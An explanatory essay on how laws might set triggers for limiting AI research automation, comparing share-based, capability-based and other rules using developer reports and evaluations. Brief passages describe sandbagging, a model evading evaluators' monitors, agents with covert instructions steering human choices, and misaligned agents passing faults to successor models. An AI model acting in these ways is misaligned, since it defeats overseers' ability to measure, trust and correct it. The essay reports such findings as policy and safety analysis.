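# How law can draw lines around the growing automation of AI research

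## What AI research automation is, and why a gradual change is hard to legislate

AI research automation is the use of artificial intelligence to develop artificial intelligence, including choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, routinely use AI this way. The practice has grown in small steps, and there was no particular day when the software stopped being a tool and became a researcher. A legislature that wants to restrict the practice, or only to learn how far it has gone, needs a trigger, meaning a condition that brings a legal duty or prohibition into force once it is met. Because the change has been gradual, there is no obvious condition to choose.

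### The stages of the work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI research cycle into four stages. In the first, researchers come up with ideas and decide which deserve scarce computing time. An idea might be a guess that some technique will raise performance, or about why a model behaves oddly. AI has made some progress at this stage, but less than at the other three. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

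Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a related test on the company's own research. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed its Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human or the AI had the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But these moments were chosen because the human had room to improve. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, so the test measures the ability to catch mistakes more than research taste in general.

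The second stage is designing the experiment, which in practice means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research. The next stage is running the experiment. For a small one, starting the program may be enough, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and somebody has to watch it for signs of failure and intervene while it runs. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff say agents (AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps) excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. One team there has stopped holding office hours for researchers with stuck experiments. The last stage is analysis, where AI draws charts and picks out patterns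 across runs, and the results suggest the next round of ideas.

Four stages are too coarse for measurement. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the American catalogue of occupations and their tasks, divides AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close human direction. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective. OpenAI sorted its own agents' output by this list and found growth in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output, and people still set the research priorities.

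Because automation is uneven across research tasks, a company may not have a single "level of automation" for a statute to refer to. Contributors to *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, rated research tasks on a similar five-level scale. Their ratings ran from 2 to 4, with more scope for autonomy in operational tasks than in design. The report concludes that autonomy is better described task by task than as one level for the whole workflow.

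### From automated tuning to a closed loop

The oldest step toward automating AI research is automated tuning. Training a model involves choosing settings, such as how far its internal numbers shift at each update. Programs that try many settings and keep the best ones were in use long before chatbots. People set the goal and the scoring method, and the program searches. Anthropic gives each new model a much harder task of the same type, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much slack the starting code contains, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing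 models with each other and with a person.

AI also produces training material for later AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. An employee of a frontier developer described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Language models also filter training data and grade solutions, jobs that would once have needed human judgement.

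Programmers adopted code assistants gradually. At Anthropic, people wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents edit entire files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

Agents can also run whole experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

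At the far end of automation, AI systems design, train and approve their successors without needing a human. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) names three arrangements leading to that point. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite decides what counts as better, while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, there is no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed have a human on the loop, although the survey notes that work inside frontier developers is visible only when the companies publish it. Pistillo and colleagues look at those companies directly and find a similar progression. Developers have handed over most of the execution to AI, are rapidly handing over review, and have kept most of the decisions.

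### Why lawmakers care

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than any human would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which it says does not exist yet. In a looser sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening, with people still involved. If a bill uses the term without specifying which sense it means, it will be unclear whether the law applies now or may never apply.

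Two worries drive the interest in AI research automation, and Toner and colleagues found that their workshop affirmed both. One is that faster AI research would bring dangerous abilities sooner, leaving companies, regulators and the public less time to notice and respond. It also matters whether safety advances arrive before those abilities, and Chan and colleagues point out that automation may accelerate safety less than capability because safety is harder to measure.

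The other worry is oversight. Agents produce more code and experiments than people can read, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the research process needs and the oversight it gets. They note that automation could also narrow this gap, because agents leave extensive logs, employers can monitor them continuously in a way no human employee would accept, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on checking. Pistillo and colleagues are more pessimistic. They describe a cycle in which an agent with goals its developers did not intend helps to train and test the next model, and so passes the fault on. This could happen before AI research is fully automated, which is a reason for lawmakers not to wait until then.

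Some have begun to act; a bipartisan bill in the US House would have a federal standards agency track self-improving AI, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports. Agreement on a trigger is another matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects self-improvement to unfold through compounding gains, without a single breakthrough moment, and sees no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. (Whether the danger itself also grows smoothly is a separate question.)

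### Rules, standards and the heap

Legal commands take two basic forms in legal theory, rules and standards. A rule attaches a fixed result to one or more triggering facts. The stock example, used in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000), is a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. Whether a driver has broken this law depends only on whether he drove faster than 65. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a judge to weigh the circumstances.

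Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules versus Standards* that rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. For Kaplow, the deeper difference is that a rule's content is settled before people act and a standard's afterwards. Legislators writing a rule for AI research must therefore know now which facts will matter in two years. If they choose a standard instead, a developer may find out what the law required only after the model exists.

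Most rules work through a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger. Speed is a good proxy for dangerous driving because a camera can measure it. People who study AI automation have had to rely on proxies too. Epoch AI describes forecasters extrapolating computing power, or the length of the tasks that AI can complete, because full automation of research has been so hard to measure directly.

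Then there is the heap. The sorites paradox (from the Greek word for heap) begins with one grain of sand, which is no heap, and adds that a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It seems to follow that no pile is ever a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* gives a version that fits lawmaking closely. Write Φ(n) for "a laboratory where AI does n per cent of the research is using AI as a mere tool". Suppose this is true when n is 1 and false when n is 100. Then

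Φ(1), and not every Φ(n) is true; therefore, for some n, Φ(n) is true and Φ(n+1) is false.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion is hard to believe because it makes a single percentage point the difference between a tool and a researcher. Studying laboratories more closely will not reveal which point it is. Adding a middle category of "partly automated" research does not help much, because that category has two boundaries to draw, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that borderline cases themselves have borderline cases.

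Law deals with gradual change by setting a cutoff. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, cites the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users a month. Nobody thinks a platform changes in nature when it gains the last of those users. On Everett's account of vague words in *Vague Disagreements and the Sorites Paradox*, people in such cases dispute where the line ought to be. So the exact number can be arbitrary and the cutoff still defensible, if its rough location serves the law's purpose. But a cutoff needs something to count, such as users, years or miles per hour, and AI research automation has no agreed unit.

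Even a countable proxy fits its purpose loosely. A speed limit of 65 is over-inclusive because it catches a careful driver doing 70 on an empty road, and under-inclusive because it misses a reckless one doing 60 in fog. Definitions of AI can fit very badly. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) collected one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would count a dollar-store calculator or a sundial as AI, while another third had no definition.

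### One ban, worded two ways

A legislature that wants to forbid runaway self-improvement might write that *no developer may use AI to accelerate the development of AI systems*. This follows the definition of automated research in Toner and colleagues, which covers any use of AI that speeds up the work. That breadth is harmless in a workshop report, but in a statute it would outlaw automated tuning, code completion and the use of language models to filter junk out of training sets, putting practically every AI developer in breach immediately.

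The drafters try again: *no developer may let AI systems build their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation*. That is close to the point at which Pistillo and colleagues would call the handover complete, and it still permits the ordinary tools. But it also permits a company where agents do everything and one employee reads an agent's summary each morning and clicks "approve". This is a design-around, a change of practice that falls just outside a rule while keeping most of what the rule was meant to restrict. The employee may exercise little judgement. The same report cites a trial in which people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

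More serious human involvement would not necessarily weaken the feedback loop in which AI improvements speed up AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this loop mathematically and separates its strength from the AI's autonomy. In the model, the loop's strength depends on how much of each improvement comes back as faster research. That share can be high even with many people involved, provided they evaluate and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently.

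The drafters could insert "meaningful" before "human", which would turn the rule into a standard and leave a court to decide what the word means. They could require a hundred hours of human review per model, but that is a proxy and invites new workarounds. Or they could look for a different trigger. The main proposals fall into five groups.

| Kind of rule | What brings a duty or limit into force |
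|---|---|
| Share-based (or ratio-based) | AI does more than a set fraction of AI research |
| Capability-based | An AI system is able to do specified things, whether or not anyone uses it that way |
| Pace-based | AI systems improve faster than a set speed |
| Process-based | Research reaches a step that a human must approve or understand |
| Reporting with case-by-case judgement | No fixed line: developers disclose what they are doing, and an authority decides each case |

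## Rules based on the share of the work that AI does

For example, a share-based rule might require an outside audit once AI does more than 25% of a developer's research, and forbid AI from doing more than 50%. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research involves AI, but that neither has proposed a level at which limits should apply.

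### The case for using a share

The concern is that people are handing AI research over to AI, and the share of the work that AI does measures this more directly than most other proxies do. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train a model would cover a developer that trains large models with human researchers, but not one that automates all of its research and uses a modest amount of computing power.

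Rules based on AI's share of the work also suit automation that increases gradually, because the law can add duties in steps. It might require a report at 10%, an audit at 25% and a licence at 50%. If each step adds only a modest burden, it matters little whether a laboratory is at 24% or 26%, which makes the sorites problem less serious. A company that has crossed a threshold can also get back below it by returning tasks to people, which is easier than making a model unlearn a skill.

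The rule can also apply before anything has gone wrong, because it doesn't require proof that a particular model is dangerous. On Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and about 26% in August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A rule with a 10% threshold would have taken effect between those months, while people still led most of the work.

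How much warning such a rule gives depends on how often someone measures AI's share of the work. Chan and colleagues caution that many of their proposed metrics are lagging indicators, which pick up automation only after it has happened. Anthropic's share rose by about four percentage points a month on average, so an annual report could reach a regulator long after the share had crossed the threshold.

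### What a law could count

AI's share of the work is easiest to measure for code. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Pistillo and colleagues give a figure above 90%, which is closer to the public estimates of Anthropic's leaders, who also include scripts and experimental code. Even the lower figure is rough, because Anthropic's system for attributing lines has gaps and some of the lines it does not attribute to Claude come from automatic generators rather than people. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Google and OpenAI also report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

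When AI writes a high share of code, the gain in useful work may be much smaller than that share suggests. One guess, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers become less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes very low-value code easy to produce. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was higher, at about four times as much output as without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

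Counting tasks comes closer to what people mean by research. The American O*NET catalogue is too vague for this. One of its fifteen tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe nearly the whole job. Epoch AI's list of over sixty tasks is much finer. Its six phases are deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing results, and communicating them. Each phase has subcategories. Running, for instance, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Where AI would plausibly take over two parts of a task at very different times, Epoch AI lists them separately. Its 0 to 5 rating scale, in full, is:

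| Rating | Label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups or polishing; the work itself stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
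| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index that applies this scale to the company's own research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree whose finest level has 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI divided the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. In August, none of the measured work was rated "autonomous", Claude "led" about 26% of it, and more than 90% was rated "collaborates" or higher. The share of Anthropic's research that counts as done by AI therefore depends on whether the law sets its threshold at "collaborates" or at the next rating up.

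Time is another option. OpenAI adds up how long its agents run and converts the total into eight-hour days. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total was still below the human one. A ratio of *r* agent days to one human day makes the agents' share of all working time

*r* / (1 + *r*),

which comes to 76% for OpenAI. Under a 50% cap on this measure, the company would have gone from compliance to a clear breach in one summer.

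*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 in August, or 86% of the total. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's, because it counts only interactive agents and compares them with the company's employees in general. An agent's hour is also not equivalent to a person's. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that OpenAI's agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention.

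Chan and colleagues would also track how researchers spend their workday. Software would classify what is on a researcher's screen as ordinary research, such as designing experiments, or work with AI, such as prompting agents and reviewing their output. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift towards work with AI as strong evidence of automation. However, the software cannot measure mental effort or record thinking done away from the screen, and a change in the company's priorities could alter how researchers spend their time for reasons unrelated to automation. Employees may also object to being monitored.

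Accountants could supply a different number, the capital share:

computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100,

where the total includes labour, computing and everything else. Companies already track these costs for budgeting and tax, and standard tax definitions of research would help with comparisons. The idea is that spending shifts from wages to computing as AI takes over work. Unfortunately, the capital share also rises when a company plans a bigger training run, when chips get more expensive, or when someone wastes computing time. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest looking at where the computing goes as well. If more of it goes to running the company's own agents, especially relative to serving customers, that is better evidence of automation. Developers guard these figures closely, and many stopped disclosing even the computing behind their initial training runs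 in 2024.

Headcount is easier to measure, since personnel departments keep the records and outsiders can estimate it from LinkedIn. It should fall if AI replaces researchers, but it could hold steady or even grow while AI takes over most tasks. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. The mix of jobs may be a better early sign. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's hiring.

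A law could also count the decisions that AI influences. After each major decision, such as launching a training run or dividing computing among teams, the company would ask staff whether AI had drafted the options or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. The answers would be subjective, and researchers may play down how much they relied on AI. A list of the actions that AI agents may take without approval would be more objective, but a company could formally require human approval and then give it with little scrutiny.

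### One laboratory, one month

These measures can give very different results for the same laboratory. A hypothetical laboratory has 100 researchers who each work 20 days in a month, for a total of 2,000 workdays. It spends $100 million on research that month, of which $85 million goes to computing, $10 million to staff and $5 million to everything else. Of the computing budget, $3 million goes to running its AI agents.

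The agents run for 6,200 workdays, in line with OpenAI's ratio, and write 920,000 of the million lines of code the laboratory merges. Of sixty listed tasks, five are rated 2, forty are rated 3 and fifteen are rated 4. Researchers spend 900 workdays directing agents and checking their output. The laboratory has as many researchers as it had a year ago. In one of its twenty major decisions, people adopted an AI recommendation with little or no change.

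| Measure | Score | What a 50% cap would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by AI | 92% | Agents write 840,000 fewer lines, or people write 840,000 more |
| Tasks rated 3 or higher | 92% | People take back the driving role in 25 tasks |
| Computing as a share of research spending | 85% | Computing falls from $85 million to $15 million, if other spending stays the same |
| Agents' share of all workdays | 76% | Agents run for about two thirds less time |
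| Researchers' time spent on agents | 45% | Researchers may spend 100 more workdays directing and checking |
| Tasks rated 4 or higher | 25% | AI may lead 15 more tasks |
| Major decisions that follow an AI recommendation | 5% | AI may settle nine more decisions |
| Cost of running agents as a share of research spending | 3% | The budget for agents may grow about thirtyfold |
| Fall in headcount over the year | 0% | The laboratory may dismiss 50 researchers |
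| Tasks rated 5 | 0% | AI may do 30 tasks alone |

A law that forbids AI from doing "more than half of AI research" would thus shut down much of this laboratory's work or leave it almost untouched, depending on how a court reads that phrase. Some of the caps would also fail to limit automation. Computing would still be about 85% of spending with every agent switched off, because training models is expensive whoever designs them. A cap on the time researchers spend with agents would discourage careful checking, since the laboratory might exceed the limit if researchers checked the agents' work more carefully and would easily comply if they stopped checking.

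### Objections and possible repairs

The statute could fix this by choosing one measure and defining it tightly. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could collect the data under a standard protocol, which would at least make companies comparable. The definitions would have to be detailed. OpenAI, for example, uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Suppose half of the invented laboratory's 100 staff do those jobs. If the law excludes their workdays but still counts every agent, the agents' share rises from 76% to 86%, even though the laboratory works exactly as before.

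Precision also has a drawback. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent said that the more concrete red lines are, the more "decoupled" they become from the danger of an intelligence explosion. That seems right for lines of code, since a court could count them easily but the count is a poor guide to who decides what to try next. The objection is weaker against measuring AI's share of tasks, but the ratings used for that measure take judgement.

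A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog objects that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't capture how AI changes *what* work a company does. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of software errors in April 2026, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without AI, the job would probably not have been done. If a law measured work by how long it would take a person, these fixes would count as four years of work done by AI, even though AI hadn't taken over any of that work from an employee.

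Task lists have a similar weakness, because the share of tasks that AI leads can change while the number it leads stays the same. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, as Epoch AI notes, so a task that people now do could disappear. If ten tasks that people lead disappear from the invented laboratory's list, the share that AI leads rises from 25% to 30%. If people instead take on ten new tasks, such as reading agents' logs, it falls to 21%.

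Statistical offices measure consumer prices with a fixed basket of goods, which they revise on a schedule. A regulator could fix the list of research tasks in the same way, so that a rise in AI's share between revisions would mean that AI had taken over work from people. But the list would become outdated faster than a basket of consumer goods. Epoch AI warns that AI might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, in which case a list based on human workflows would miss the work that mattered.

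Padding is perhaps the hardest problem for any measure based on volume. For roughly 1% of its monthly budget, the invented laboratory could hire 210 people at $5,000 a month to label data. They would add 4,200 human workdays and lower the agents' share to exactly 50%, even though the agents would do as much work as before. If faster chips let the agents do the same work in half the time, their share would also drop, from 76% to 61%.

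Lawmakers could count only the hours that qualified researchers spend on listed tasks. This would make the rule more expensive to get around, since researchers cost much more than data labellers. But somebody would have to decide who is qualified and whether the work is genuine, which would make the rule much like a standard.

Tasks also differ in importance. Chan and colleagues describe a company where AI does nearly everything, but one activity still done by humans, such as setting the research direction, slows down the rest. If AI took over that activity, progress could accelerate dramatically while the measured share barely changed. On a list of sixty equally weighted tasks, one task counts for less than two percentage points.

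Weighting the tasks can correct for this. Suppose that six of the invented laboratory's sixty tasks concern what to work on, that AI leads none of them, and that a regulator gives those six half of the total weight. The laboratory's share falls from 25% to 14%, since AI leads 15 of the other 54 tasks. If AI later took the lead on all six, the weighted share would rise to 64%, compared with 35% if all tasks counted equally. But choosing the weights requires a theory of which tasks hold AI progress back, and experts disagree about how the share of automated work relates to the speed of progress. The weights would also need to change as AI removed one bottleneck and exposed another.

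Chan and colleagues suggest using several metrics together, because no single one tracks automation perfectly. They would worry more, for instance, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-produced work were also rising. This is sensible advice for an analyst, but a legislator must also decide whether to join the conditions with "and" or with "or". If a rule applies only when agents account for over half the working time *and* AI leads over a fifth of the tasks, a laboratory can escape it by manipulating whichever number is easier to change, and the 210 data labellers are enough to do that. If the rule says "or", manipulating one number no longer works, but the law will catch some companies because of a single unusual figure. The "or" rule looks better where the consequence is only an audit. An outright ban under either rule would depend heavily on unreliable numbers.

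Most of the data for any formula come from the companies, which Chan and colleagues note could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outside checks are possible but difficult. METR, an evaluation group, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. A regulator with legal powers could insist on seeing such material. It might still struggle to derive a number from it, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports significant uncertainty among both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers.

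Bodkin and colleagues favor testing whether staff understand the work over measuring how much of it AI does, partly because it is hard to say which value of a metric is too high.

### A ratio that European law already uses

AI law has a working share-based rule, though for a simpler problem. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Companies often take someone else's model and train it further, and at some point they have changed it enough that they should be responsible for the result. Like the automation of AI research, this change is gradual and has no natural boundary. Under the indicative threshold in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to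 train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold is 10²⁴.

The one-third ratio avoids most of the problems with shares of research because both quantities are in the same unit and the original training run is over, so the modifier cannot inflate the denominator. If the modifier does not know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one in the Act's highest-risk class. American export controls also use a percentage, for the value of controlled US content in foreign-made goods.

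A rule on AI research could also use a frozen denominator, for example by comparing the computing that a developer's agents use for research with the computing that trained its previous model. Hiring more staff would not change this percentage, and developers already meter their computing carefully. The law would have to specify the period. If the invented laboratory's last model took $60 million of computing at the same prices, its agents' computing would equal 5% of that over one month and 60% over a year. The percentage would measure how heavily the developer uses agents, rather than their share of the research. If each new model takes more computing to train than the last, the same percentage limit would permit more automation every time.

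## Rules based on what an AI system can do

A capability-based rule might require a licence for any AI system that could replace a developer's entire research staff, even if the developer does not plan to dismiss anyone.

### The case for testing the system

Under a rule based on what an AI system can do, a regulator would test the model and could ignore the payroll. Hiring 210 data labellers could get the hypothetical laboratory under a 50% cap on agents' working time, but it would not help with this kind of rule. Adding tasks to a list or changing job titles would not help either.

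A developer can also test a new model before giving it any real work, whereas nobody can measure AI's share of the research until AI is already doing some of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on severe risks, ties safeguards to two levels of capability. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development.

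Rules based on capability can also address theft. Someone who steals a model that could automate AI research can use it for that, however cautious its developer was. A cap on the developer's own use of AI doesn't address this risk, but a rule could attach security duties to any model with that capability. The drawback is that such a rule would also cover a hospital that uses the same model to sort its mail. A statute could avoid this by putting the duties on whoever trains the model.

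For AI research, the test has to come before *internal* use, because developers use new models in their own research first. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's top model, Mythos, and that the company does not plan to release. A law that required testing only for products would not cover it. Anthropic does review models before using them internally, but the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this early review is much shorter and consists mostly of discussions among key staff, relying mostly or entirely on evidence from older versions of the model.

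### Where developers draw the line

A legislature could start from the definitions that the large developers already have. OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving each of the company's researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI treats this as an early milestone, when self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. It wants its safety and security work well advanced before a model reaches Critical, the level for fully automated AI research. The only safeguards it lists for High self-improvement are security controls.

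Google DeepMind sets a higher threshold. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the automation level if it can do everything that any team of AI researchers at Google does, at roughly the same total cost. A separate level covers models that have already substantially sped up AI progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and probably well suited to current systems. A model crosses the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" and do so at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. (A doubling in the pace of AI progress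 would also count.)

Because of the cost condition, a fall in computing prices can move a system across a line even if its abilities haven't changed. The invented laboratory spends $10 million a month on staff. If they are all researchers, a system that could replace them for $30 million a month would cross Anthropic's line but not Google DeepMind's. A system that could replace them for $80 million a month would cross neither. If computing prices then halved, that system would cost $40 million a month and cross Anthropic's line.

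These definitions also depend on the company's staff. Anthropic's threshold becomes harder to reach if the company hires better researchers, and easier if it keeps only those who do routine work. OpenAI's depends on what its researchers could do in 2024, which will be harder to judge as fewer of them remember working that way. A statute would do better with a fixed reference group, such as a panel of experienced researchers from several companies who attempt the same tasks as the model. Such a panel would be expensive, and it may be impractical for projects lasting months, but it would make the threshold the same for every developer.

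### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban AI systems based on their capabilities. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI, a term that usually means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It would also outlaw systems with certain listed "precursor" traits.

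If the law covered only superintelligence, a regulator could confirm a breach only after somebody had built it, so the bill also lists precursors. But *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason in November 2026, objects that the bill would cover systems that already exist.

This objection applies to any trait that a law defines only as an ability, without saying how well the system must perform. If the list of banned traits included "able to improve the code that trains AI systems", Claude Mythos Preview would be illegal, because it could already do this in April 2026. A ban on systems "able to replace an entire research staff" would allow today's models, but there would be little warning, because a system with that trait could presumably start building its successor straight away. To set a threshold between these two, a drafter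 has to specify how well the system must do the task, and somebody then has to measure its performance.

### How a test works, and how it wears out

To test for research ability, evaluators choose tasks that resemble parts of the job, give an AI agent a computer and a time limit, and score the result. They also decide in advance what score would be worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five such tests. In one, the agent gets a single high-end chip and a small language model's training code, and has to reach a target quality as quickly as possible. The score is

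(*t*₀ − *t*) / *t*₀,

where *t*₀ is the original training time and *t* is the agent's. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 would mean training the model in no time at all. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which would cut an hour of training to about 17 minutes. OpenAI cautions that success on this small problem does not demonstrate the ability to design and operate a training run at the scale of its largest models.

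Another test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which is below the level OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so if a statute set its trigger at 80%, solving one more bug would have put the model over it. If the 41 bugs were a random sample of all such bugs, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

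Tests also become less useful over time. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is more capable, or how far the models' abilities exceed what the test measures. OpenAI dropped one older self-improvement test partly because it was becoming saturated. It dropped another after finding that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which made the overall results harder to interpret.

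Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows what can happen when a model becomes too capable for its tests to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 was at or near saturation on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set, it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 that the test's designer had set as the threshold for matching an entry-level researcher. Anthropic treated a score below the threshold as evidence that a model lacked this ability, but did not treat a higher score as proof that a model had it. It therefore looked at other evidence and concluded that the model could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job. That is reasonable for a company assessing its own risks. But if a statute had used the same test and threshold as its trigger, it would have applied to the model before anyone considered the other evidence.

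Anthropic now writes that it cannot say in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a serious problem for a legislature that wants a rule rather than a standard. A statute could name the capability and let an agency choose and replace the tests, but developers would then be less certain whether their models had crossed the threshold.

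A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when evaluators pushed it to evade their monitors, but did not find it doing so on its own. A developer facing a costly legal duty might also put little effort into getting its model to perform well. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. If testers cannot overcome sandbagging, OpenAI suggests using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

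### Asking the staff

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey because most of its tests were saturated. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, assuming improvements in tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it do things like run code and keep notes. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Staff said that it could not manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself and that it lacked taste. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests that their jobs were very different or that they were guessing.

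METR assessed this evidence in May 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that five of the 16 respondents had at first chosen something other than the lowest option. Anthropic followed up with those five and said that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anybody, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

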